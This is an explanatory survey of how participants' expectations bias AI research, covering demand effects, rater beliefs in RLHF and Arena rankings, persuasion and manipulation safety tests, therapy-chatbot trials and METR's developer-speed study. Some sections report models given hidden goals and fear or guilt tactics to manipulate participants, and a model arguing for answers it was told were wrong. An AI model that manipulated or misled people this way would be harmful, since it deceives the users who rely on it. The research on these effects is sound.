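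*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* predicted no significant difference in clicking performance, and counted its predictions as supported when it found none. A note under the results correctly adds that this result is consistent with no difference but doesn't confirm it. Smaller samples also make a non-significant result more likely, so a weaker study has a better chance of supporting such a prediction. The data could have supported a stronger claim. The biosensor description made the students somewhere between about 1% worse and 4% better at pointing, which would pass an equivalence test with a 5% margin if the researchers had chosen that margin beforehand.

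Morabito and colleagues' claim that descriptions don't affect the quality of people's work is less well supported, because the 90% interval for the effect of one step up in the description reaches about 0.35 standard deviations.

Showing that two conditions are equivalent takes about as many people as finding a difference the size of the equivalence margin. If the true difference is zero, a margin of 0.3 needs about 190 people per group, and a margin of 0.1 needs about 1,700.

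### Telling participants the hypothesis

Even a large, randomised study with a clear result may have measured demand characteristics. In their abstract, Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025) note that researchers who study how people use computers often do not control for these, because they consider computerised experiments immune to some experimenter biases. One way to check is to tell participants what result the researchers expect and measure how much the answers change.

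de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, did this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or doing tedious work. Some participants read that the researchers expected people with these instructions to do more than they normally would (give more, or work harder), and others read that they expected less. The gap between the two averaged 0.13 standard deviations. It was close to zero for unpaid work and largest, at 0.29, for people deciding how much money to return to someone who had trusted them with it.

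A stronger version used the wording "You will do us a favor if" to ask people to do more, or less, than they normally would. The average gap rose to 0.6 and reached 1.06 in one task. Most online studies of AI are probably closer to the weak version, but a test in which a manager asks staff to try the company's own chatbot may be closer to the strong one.

The method also gives limits for a treatment effect. Suppose people who read that a chatbot is caring rate its empathy at 5.2 when the researchers say they expect high ratings and 5.0 when they say they expect low ones. People who read a neutral description rate it at 4.6 and 4.5, respectively. The lower limit of the effect is then 5.0 − 4.6 = 0.4, and the upper limit is 5.2 − 4.5 = 0.7. The effect without any demand should lie in between, provided that people go along with the researchers rather than defy them, and that the hidden cues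 in the original study were weaker than the open ones. When de Quidt and colleagues applied this to the effect of pay on effort, even the strong version of the method left a clear effect.

Mummolo and Peterson gave participants a hint about the hypothesis, stated it outright, or told different people to expect opposite results, and none of this reliably changed the treatment effects. In later surveys they added a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. The bonus changed the effects in some experiments, but not on average across all of them.

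This is reassuring, but many participants never took in the hypothesis. In the first survey, stating it raised the share who could later pick it from a list by only 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in the other. If those extra people had each shifted their answers by half a standard deviation, the average would have moved by less than 0.1 standard deviations. Demand effects could therefore be stronger among attentive participants than the overall result suggests.

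In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), information about the hypothesis changed what the 2,254 participants thought each study was about, but not their behaviour, judgments or attitudes. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* found a higher average effect, 0.21, across a wider range of studies. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude from recent evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

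So demand effects alone are unlikely to explain a difference of 0.5 standard deviations in an online study, but they could explain one of 0.1 or 0.2. They are harder to measure when the study is about expectations, because telling people "we expect you to find this chatbot empathetic" reveals the hypothesis and also gives them a reason to think the chatbot is empathetic. If their ratings rise, part of the increase may be an ordinary placebo effect, in which case the test overstates the demand effect.

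### What to look for in a published study

- The exact words that each group read, and whether people answered the questions about expectations before or after reading them.
- Whether chance decided who got which description. If the researchers grouped people by what they said they believed, the comparison can't show what the belief caused.
- Whether the groups differed in only one thing. A claim about a description needs the same model in both groups, and a claim about a model needs the same description.
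- A question about belief as well as memory, with the answers for each group.
- How many people the researchers excluded from each group, and whether the result holds with everyone included.
- The number of people, not just of ratings, and the interval around the main result. A claim of "no effect" also needs a margin that the researchers chose in advance.
- Any outcome besides opinions, such as a score from graders who didn't know the groups.
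- Some test of demand, or at least a question about what participants thought the study was for.

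## Collecting preference data for training

If raters choose a response partly because of who they think wrote it, that belief can influence how the model behaves after RLHF. How much this matters depends mainly on whether raters can tell the sources apart.

### The Bradley-Terry model with a belief term

Most reward models rely on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a reward, r, and the chance that someone prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

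P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

If the rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. A wins 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. The log-odds, ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), convert A's chance of winning, P, back into the difference in rewards. During training, developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

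Now let b(A) be the amount that a rater's belief about the source of A adds to its appeal, on the same scale:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B) + b(A) − b(B))

If the rater believes the same thing about both sources, b(A) equals b(B) and the terms cancel, however strong the belief is. Someone who dislikes all AI can still compare two AI responses fairly. The terms also cancel when both responses come from one model, as they often do in RLHF, even if the rater knows that model's name. They don't cancel when the rater has a higher opinion of one model and knows or guesses which response it wrote.

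This assumes that a belief adds a fixed amount to each response, but a shared belief can also make raters less careful. Suppose response B contains a mistake, so careful raters choose response A 73% of the time. If half the raters trust the AI too much to notice the mistake and choose at random, A wins only 62% of the time, and the reward model learns too small a penalty for mistakes. Something like this may have happened in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where annotators corrected labels that an AI had suggested. Those who liked AI more left more of its mistakes uncorrected, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. But over half the annotators skipped the survey about their attitudes, and people who like AI may differ in other ways.

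### An illustration in Elo points

In Zhu and colleagues' label-swapping experiment, people chose the AI's rephrased text 51.2% of the time without labels and 68.4% when the labels were swapped. The log-odds of these figures are 0.05 and 0.77, so the swapped labels added 0.72. Leaderboards usually convert such differences to the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One unit of log-odds is 400 ÷ ln(10), or about 174 points, so the swapped labels added about 126 points.

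As an illustration, suppose that recognising a famous model affects raters as much as those labels did:

| What raters know | Famous model wins | Shift in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognises the source | 51.2% | 0 |
| Raters identify the source in one case in five | 54.6% | 24 |
| Everyone guesses, and 60% are right | 55.1% | 27 |
| Everyone knows | 68.4% | 126 |

The second row is a weighted average: 0.8 × 51.2% + 0.2 × 68.4% = 54.6%. In the third row, wrong guesses help the other model, so they offset most of the right ones. (For wrong guesses, the calculation uses the 35.2% that the AI texts won under their true labels.)

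The real figures could be quite different, because Zhu and colleagues compared "human" with "AI" rather than one company's model with another's. The change in percentage also depends on how close the contest is. A shift of 0.72 raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 95% chance only to about 97.5%.

The formula is only approximate, especially for closely related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested it on 1.8 million votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare unnamed models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. The conversion to Elo points is therefore least reliable when a company compares a new version with the old one.

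### What the reward model learns

A reward model receives the prompt and the responses, but no record of what the rater believed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context". It proves that standard training in effect ranks responses by Borda count, a response's average chance of beating the others across all hidden contexts.

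A minority of raters can reverse a close result. Suppose raters who judge only the text choose A over B 48% of the time, and those who recognise A's famous author choose it 65% of the time. If one rater in five recognises the author, A wins 51.4% of the votes overall. The reward model then scores A above B, although B is slightly better on the text alone.

The reward model isn't given raters' beliefs about who wrote a response, so it could learn the effect of those beliefs only through features of the text. If raters recognise the famous model by its short headings, responses with short headings will win more often than their quality explains. The reward model would then learn to score short headings higher, and an AI trained on those scores would use more of them, even if no rater liked the headings themselves.

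This step is an inference, because there seems to be no published experiment that changed only what raters believed about the source and then measured what a reward model learned. Researchers could test it by showing two groups of raters the same pairs of texts, with the model names swapped for one group, and then training a separate reward model on each group's choices. If the raters' beliefs affect what the reward models learn, each reward model should favour writing from whichever model its raters saw under the more famous name, even when it scores new texts without names.

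The indirect evidence makes the inference plausible, because a model's writing contains enough information to identify it. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers could tell very accurately which model had written a text, and that shuffling the words reduced their accuracy only slightly. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Identification is harder within a model family. The classifiers in the 2025 paper picked the right one of four sizes of Qwen 2.5 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

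A reward model can also learn to favour a feature that raters don't care about, simply because it tends to appear in better answers, as Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed in *Alignment Tampering*. A feature common in answers from an admired source might gain an advantage in the same way.

Training may enlarge a small bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined data used to train four reward models. When only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. But on test pairs that differed mainly in jargon, the trained models favoured jargon far more than people did, and disagreed with the majority of human raters more than half the time. This doesn't prove that the slight lean in the data caused the models' preference. However, disagreement across five features like jargon fell from 39.4% to 32.5%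 after training on extra examples in which the response that exaggerated the feature lost.

### How exposed each kind of feedback is

No study seems to have measured the belief term in every kind of feedback that developers collect. This ranking is a judgement based on what raters can find out and whether their beliefs can cancel:

| Kind of feedback | What raters know about the source | Exposure |
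|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators comparing short anonymous pairs | Nothing, unless they recognise the style | Lowest |
| Paid annotators holding long conversations | Nothing at first, but clues build up | Fairly low |
| Public leaderboards that hide names until the vote | Nothing officially, but regular visitors can learn each model's habits | Moderate |
| Thumbs-up ratings in a product | The product's name and often its publicity | Highest |

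Paid annotators who compare pairs of short, anonymous responses have little text to help them guess which model wrote which, and a good interface gives them no other clues. The data company Surge AI describes an evaluation of two OpenAI models in which the evaluators saw only "Model A" and "Model B", with the labels randomised for each conversation. If the labels had stayed the same, an evaluator who worked out that Model A was the newer model could have used this knowledge in every later comparison.

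Long conversations give annotators more time to recognise a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an early Anthropic interface in which annotators talked with a model and chose between two answers. The book calls designing such interfaces "more of an art than a science" because researchers have not properly studied small changes to them.

Earlier replies can affect a later choice even when the new responses are anonymous. Arena lets visitors chat with a model they pick by name, and since March 2026 it has turned 10% of these chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the earlier replies. Visitors may have recognised the company they had chosen, or a reply in the same style may have suited the conversation better. Arena now includes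 a term for this advantage in its Bradley-Terry calculation, which removes it from the rankings whatever its cause.

On Arena's main leaderboard, visitors write a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote. Visitors can also choose models by name to compare, but Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels, usually until each has at least 1,000 votes. If a company then releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also gives companies conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

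Visitors can get around the anonymity by asking a model what it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) used this method to identify 64 unreleased models on Arena, from 10 companies, while another 14 gave no usable answer. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, and in January 2026 it began applying this filter more consistently. But no filter can detect a visitor who recognises a model by its style. Arena also shows the names immediately after each vote, which gives regular visitors practice at matching styles to companies. Paid annotators who never learn the names don't get this practice, so leaderboards are probably more exposed to priming.

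Thumbs-up ratings are the most exposed to priming because the user knows the product and rates only one reply, so the effect of their belief can't cancel out as it can when two replies are compared. If r is the quality of the reply, b is the effect of the user's belief, and t is how good a reply must seem before the user approves of it, the chance of a thumbs-up is roughly logistic(r + b − t). A favourable belief worth 0.5 would raise a 50% approval rate to 62% without any change in the replies. This does little harm if a company compares replies from one model while its reputation stays the same, since b is about equal for all of them. But if the company combines ratings from before and after a big launch, approval caused by the publicity could be attributed to the new model's style.

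Knowing the product's name is much less of a problem when users choose between responses from the same product. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two examples: ChatGPT shows a user two completions from different test models, and Midjourney offers several images and trains on the user's selection. A fan of Midjourney may overrate all of its images, but that doesn't affect which one they pick.

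### What annotators are told to do

Raters' instructions can also change their choices when the source has no effect. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a game in which a vehicle earns points by collecting things and reaching a goal. Participants then compared pairs of short paths. One path might earn more points straight away while the other made better progress towards the goal, so people could reasonably judge them either by immediate points or by the quality of the decisions. The researchers tried to push people towards one of these rules without changing how the game awarded points:

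| What the researchers changed | People per group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed a score for each path under one rule | 39 to 43 | Choices moved towards either rule |
| Trained people to use one rule | 10 | Choices moved towards either rule |
| Trained people in one game, then tested them in another | 10 | Choices moved towards immediate points only |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small shifts, significant only for immediate points |

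The researchers displayed a score without telling participants to use it, and seeing it changed their choices. In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" and the others asked about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". A later version used a game with an element of chance and a question meant to encourage a third rule. The question instead moved people significantly towards favouring good decision-making, so a change of wording can have unintended effects.

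The significance tests seem to treat every comparison as independent, although about 500 of them could come from 10 people. The effects of wording are therefore very uncertain. Choosing a path in a game is also unlike judging a chatbot's answer. Still, the experiments show that people who understand a task the same way can state different preferences depending on how researchers ask. This can be useful, since rewards learned from the altered choices usually led to better play. It becomes a problem when a developer combines data from annotators who had different instructions, because the instructions are then another hidden context.

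Annotators also know that they are training an AI, which may change what they choose. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people decide whether to accept proposed splits of a sum of money. In five studies, people changed their behaviour when they knew it would train an AI, to teach the AI the habits they wanted it to have. An annotator might similarly choose the answer they think an AI should give over the one they would find more useful. Knowing that they are training an AI applies equally to both responses, but its effect doesn't cancel out because it changes the standard they use to compare them.

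Outside influences probably matter most when raters have no firm opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. It recommends repeating some questions and varying the wording to see whose answers stay consistent. Such checks could reveal raters who are easily swayed, but a rater who consistently favours one company's style would look very reliable.

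### What blind comparison leaves

Blind pairwise comparison arguably already removes most of the problem. Raters' general beliefs about AI apply to both responses and so cancel out, and most of the effect of a famous name disappears if raters rarely recognise the source. Zhu and colleagues' workers could hardly tell human rephrasings from AI ones without labels. Morabito and colleagues extend their warning about oversold models to the preference data behind leaderboards, but their participants saw a model's supposed name and rated that model on its own. Leaderboards like Arena hide the names and have raters compare two responses.

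Raters who recognise the source may not let it affect their judgement. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters flagged AI-written advice as AI far more often than they flagged human advice, but still preferred the AI's advice. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), people who could tell an AI's answers from a therapist's did not rate the answers significantly differently from people who couldn't. Neither result shows that recognition had no effect. The experts might have preferred the AI's advice even more strongly if they hadn't recognised it, and people who are good at spotting AI may also judge answers differently for other reasons.

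The largest remaining uncertainty is how often human raters recognise a particular model. People are probably much worse at this than Claude Opus 5.5, but those who compare the same few models every day may become quite good at it. A developer could measure this cheaply by asking a separate group of experienced annotators to guess which model wrote some responses, without rating them. Asking the original raters after they choose would be less informative, because they might guess that the response they preferred came from the model they admire.

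If the guesses are barely better than chance, blinding has probably made the belief term too small to worry about in ordinary training data. But even a shift of 24 Elo points could change the order of closely matched models on a leaderboard. Blinding doesn't correct for annotators who trust all AI too much to check for mistakes, or for the effects of the instructions annotators receive.

### Liking the text itself

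People may also prefer agreeable, confident or neatly formatted answers when they don't know who wrote them. Hiding the source doesn't remove this preference, because it comes from the text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that AI judges favoured their own medical answers even when researchers hid the names, and that showing the names made little difference.

Such preferences vary with the feature and the rater. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' data, annotators chose a structured response over an unstructured one 65.5% of the time. When the researchers rewrote answers to be more flattering, people chose the new version only about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time.

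A company can exploit these preferences even on a perfectly blind leaderboard. In 2025, Meta customised a version of its Llama 4 model to appeal to human raters and tested it on Arena. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena also added the publicly released version to the site for comparison.

To reduce the influence of style, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Arena, added differences in length and in the numbers of headings and lists to its Bradley-Terry calculation. The differences that remain between models should then depend less on formatting. The method works for features that a computer can count, but it can't adjust for voters' beliefs that weren't recorded. It also can't show whether voters liked headings in their own right or because they associated them with a famous model.

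When a reward model gives high scores to a certain style, developers can't tell from the scores whether raters liked the style or the company they associated with it. To separate the two, developers have to vary the names raters see during data collection, for instance by showing a small random share of raters the same pairs with the names swapped. They should keep those raters' choices out of the training data and tell the raters afterwards that some of the names were false.

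## Testing safety on human participants

Researchers who test a model's safety on people can rarely hide from them whether an AI is involved. Most participants in a persuasion experiment can tell that they are talking to an AI, and those in an uplift trial know whether they have access to one. Their expectations can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, so a developer deciding whether to release it needs to know which error is more likely.

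### Persuasion and manipulation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent tests of persuasion, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. Most participants discussed a British policy with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI shifted opinions by about 14 points out of 100 more than a neutral chat on an unrelated topic did, and by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

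The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had, but many could probably work it out. The AI replied in under a second with almost 300 words on average, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. In a smaller experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) called every partner "an advisor" and slowed the AI's replies. Even so, 94% of the people who talked to the AI identified it as an AI.

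Knowing that an AI wrote a message seems to make little difference to how much it persuades people. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an expert AI had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the labels, although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it. Both labels described the author as an expert, so the experiment is weaker evidence about messages from an ordinary chatbot.

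Rauchfleisch and Jungherr offer firmer evidence because they ran an equivalence test. Their AI label changed persuasion by less than 3.7 points in either direction. Most participants had recognised the AI anyway, and 29.5% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one. Labels have a larger effect on how empathetic a reply seems and on which of two similar texts people prefer, perhaps because an argument gives readers something besides the label to judge.

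Telling people what the AI is trying to do can matter more. In the political experiments described earlier, warnings and disclosed instructions roughly halved persuasion. But *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found that announcing the AI's aim had no clear effect when it argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 after an ordinary conversation and by 9.1 points when participants were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds.

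The comparison could not reliably detect a difference smaller than 6 or 7 points, so the announcement may have had a moderate effect. The researchers calculated, though, at least a 97% chance that it left at least half of the persuasive effect intact. The wording may explain why the results differ from those of the political studies. Orchinik and Rand warned people that an AI may present information selectively, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed that the AI had been told to conceal its goal. Both gave people a reason to doubt the AI's honesty, whereas an AI that is openly trying to change someone's mind can still tell the truth. Conspiracy theories also depend more on facts than many political opinions do, and the AI lost most of its effect when Costello and colleagues told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

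People who already trusted AI more were also persuaded somewhat more. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point on a seven-point trust scale was associated with 2.1 points more persuasion. People with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below average) still moved 10.7 points more than the control group. The experiments did not assign trust levels, so something else about trusting people may explain the link.

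Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation kept the AI's aim secret until the end. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. The nine experiments covered public policy, investments and health supplements, and each had a cover story. In the investment task, for instance, participants thought they were trying out a new AI platform. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of about equal size:

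- One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and orders to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.
- Another talked to a model with a hidden goal but no such orders, and with instructions not to deceive.
- The control group read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to an AI.

Besides beliefs, the study measured whether people would sign a petition, give up part of a bonus for a charity, or stake a bonus on their investment plan. On policy, both versions of the model were better than the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to commit to a petition, but not at getting them to donate. On investments, both versions changed beliefs and made people more likely to stake their bonus. On health, the results were mixed, and the model without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did.

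The cards make this a demanding comparison because they were persuasive themselves. The results measure the AI's effect beyond that of slanted cards, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' 14 points measure an AI's effect beyond that of a chat about an unrelated topic. But the cards don't equalise participants' expectations. Someone who signs up to test an AI platform and gets a set of cards may lose interest, which would make the AI look more manipulative than it is. The cards' presentation also mattered. In the health task, they supposedly contained reviews from focus groups, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest made them unusually convincing.

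Comparing the two AI groups avoids most of this, since people in both had the same cover story and the same kind of conversation. In the policy experiments, the model instructed to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other model. Yet the two models' effects on people often didn't differ significantly. Different expectations can't easily explain that result, because participants had no information about which instructions their model had.

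To stop participants from discovering that the charities were invented, the researchers forbade them to leave the browser window, which also kept them from checking the AI's claims. Real users can look things up, so the experiment may overstate how easily the model would mislead them.

Expectations can bias a persuasion study in either direction. A warning in the consent form will probably make the model look safer than it would be with unsuspecting users. Participants who guess that the researchers want to see opinions change may report a change to please them, which makes the model look more dangerous. In the best available design, researchers give every group the same cover story and compare the model with another persuader. They also include a choice that requires participants to give something up, and ask for their opinions again months later.

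Authorized deception seems workable here. Jones and colleagues stated in their consent form that some deception was necessary, and their AI still persuaded most participants in several of the experiments. Akbulut and colleagues explained the deception afterwards with a video and a compulsory quiz.

Even when a study hides its purpose, dropouts can bias its results. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) concealed that their chatbots framed defence spending in terms of particular values, to limit demand effects. They recruited 514 people but analysed only 336, partly because they required at least six exchanges with the chatbot. People who found its slant irritating could have quit before the sixth, leaving a more persuadable group.

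### Trust ratings and actual reliance

An evaluator might hope to avoid persuasion experiments by asking people how much they trust the model. That works badly, because ratings and behaviour often change by different amounts:

| What changed | Ratings of the AI | Beliefs or choices |
|---|---|---|
| Label saying "AI-generated" (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Warmth changed by less than 5.2 points out of 100 | Persuasion changed by less than 3.7 points |
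| Chatbot's instructions added to the label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 5 points colder out of 100 | Persuasion about half as large |
| Warning about AI persuasion (Orchinik and Rand) | No clear fall in trust in AI generally | Persuasion about half as large |
| Advisor wrong four times instead of right (Jones and colleagues) | Rated as wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7) | Equally likely to take its next piece of advice |

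The last row comes from an experiment in which 128 students answered difficult questions about science and logic, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The model argued for whatever answer the researchers had assigned it. In one group, it was wrong in all of the first four conversations, and nobody told the students. These students rated the model as wrong more often than students whose model had been right every time, but 89% of them accepted its answer in the fifth conversation, compared with 90% of the students whose model had been right.

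In a separate experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 95% of students for whom it had always been right and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. A third experiment, which randomly assigned who got this feedback, found the same pattern. Beliefs about an AI's reliability may therefore have little effect on behaviour until people can check its answers.

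The ratings also didn't show whether the advice was mistaken or deliberately misleading. Students who knew that the advisor had been wrong were about equally inclined to think that it had made mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the wrong answers. A question such as "Did the AI seem honest?" would therefore be a poor test for manipulation.

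Smith and colleagues found that warning labels on manipulative tactics, shown during a conversation, greatly reduced the tactics' influence but didn't affect people's confidence in the beliefs they ended up with. An evaluator who measured only confidence would have missed this effect.

### Therapy chatbots and companions

Many trials of therapy chatbots compare people who get the chatbot with people on a waiting list. The best-known is *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025), which tested a chatbot called Therabot. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of AI in mental health, singles it out. The trial had 210 participants with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among those with depression, scores on a symptom questionnaire fell by 6.1 points after four weeks with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list.

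People on the waiting list improved by 2.6 points, a gain that Therabot's users would probably have made anyway as a bad spell passed. The other 3.5 points combine several effects. Therabot may have given good advice, but its users also had something to do every day, expected to get better and felt that someone had taken their problem seriously. People on the waiting list may also have put off looking for other help, and so improved less than they would have without the trial.

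All of these probably favour the chatbot. The difference was about 0.85 standard deviations, while the average placebo effect on patients' own reports in the 2010 medical review was 0.26. A placebo effect of that size would explain less than a third of the benefit. But a chatbot that replies at length to someone's troubles could raise far stronger hopes than a pill does, so the placebo effect may explain a larger share.

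*Leveraging expectation effects to improve outcomes* cites a review of 81 samples with 12,722 psychotherapy patients, in which those who expected more from treatment tended to do better. The correlation was 0.18, so expectations accounted for only about 3% of the variation in patients' outcomes. This may overstate their effect, because patients with milder problems have good reason to be optimistic. But a correlation within treated groups can also miss a benefit that nearly every patient gets from hoping to improve.

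*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled trials of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations but anxiety by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. If users had given better answers to every question out of gratitude, their anxiety scores should have improved too. The difference counts against a general reporting bias, though the two results come from partly different trials and patients may have expected help mainly with depression.

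Better studies compare one chatbot with another. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Comparing the two chatbots can show whether the therapeutic design adds any benefit beyond talking with an AI, if people expect equal help from both. The questionnaire group shows how much people improve without either.

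*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week trial that blinded 160 people to which version of the Woebot chatbot they used. One version included generative AI and the other followed fixed rules. Both had the same name and friendly character, so users were promised the same thing. Users could still have guessed their version from how well it understood them.

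A trial can also vary who helps the patient separately from who the patient thinks is helping. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* did this with feedback on patients' work. Beforehand, 349 people rated the treatment's credibility with each kind of feedback. The treatment scored 35.0 with human feedback and 30.0 with AI feedback, and 74% rated the human version higher.

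Despite these attitudes, patients' symptoms were similar whichever source of feedback they had and whichever they believed they had, but the trial was too small to rule out modest differences. On a standard depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the interval for the difference between human and AI feedback ran from about 1 point in one direction to 2 in the other. Everyone also got the same online therapy, so patients could have had hopes for the therapy as well as the feedback.

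Suppose that half of a chatbot's benefit comes from users expecting to feel better. That half is real, because a patient who can sleep and work again has gained something, whatever the cause. A health service choosing between this chatbot and no treatment can reasonably count the whole benefit. But the half that comes from expectation doesn't show whether this chatbot gives better advice than another, and it might disappear after bad press about the chatbot. It also doesn't show that the chatbot is safe in a crisis, when its advice matters far more than the user's expectations.

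Expectations can also hide harm. Someone who is sure that a chatbot is helping may overlook bad advice or put off seeing a doctor. Trials should record harmful events separately from satisfaction and, where possible, have symptoms assessed by someone who doesn't know which group each participant is in.

### A month of ordinary chatbot use

Expectations could bias studies of dependence in either direction. People who have read about AI addiction may look for signs of it in themselves, while others may be too embarrassed to admit they rely on a chatbot.

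The main long trial is Fang and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) note in *Generative Confidants* that people who used it more than required reported less socialising, more emotional dependence and more problematic use.

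That result doesn't establish that heavier use causes loneliness, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Loneliness may instead lead people to use ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so random assignment can show the effect of a voice or a topic, but not the effect of using ChatGPT compared with not using it.

People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to depend on it more. Trust may have encouraged dependence, or people may have come to trust something they already relied on. To find out, researchers could tell people different things about the chatbot at the start and follow them for a month.

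Short experiments may miss how such trust develops. Volpato and colleagues collected diaries from 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support and then interviewed them. The participants described trust that grew from familiarity as the AI's replies became more personal. They were volunteers who already liked using AI this way, so their experiences can't be used to estimate how common this is. But their accounts suggest that a single priming statement doesn't closely reproduce the effects of months of use.

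### When developers misjudged their own speed

Self-reports are especially risky in uplift trials. The clearest demonstration is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), a study from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers to work on large software projects that they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. When it was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers recorded the developers' screens as they worked.

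| Source | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers thought that a task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 80 with it, but it actually took about 119. Weeks of experience had barely changed their minds. A survey of these developers would have wrongly found a substantial speed-up. People who solved word puzzles with a sham AI made a similar mistake.

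Optimism about AI could have slowed the developers by changing how they used it. Someone who expects AI to save a quarter of their time may keep rewriting a prompt long after it would have been quicker to write the code. METR listed over-optimism among the likely causes of the slowdown, along with the developers' deep knowledge of their projects. If over-optimism did contribute, the developers really lost time, but partly because of their beliefs, so the slowdown doesn't reflect the models alone. Developers who were keen on AI might also have worked less hard on the tasks without it, but that would have made AI look faster, so it is unlikely to explain the slowdown.

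The interval ran from about 2% to 39% slower, and the result applies to tools that are now long out of date. METR began a new round in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes the problems with it. For developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

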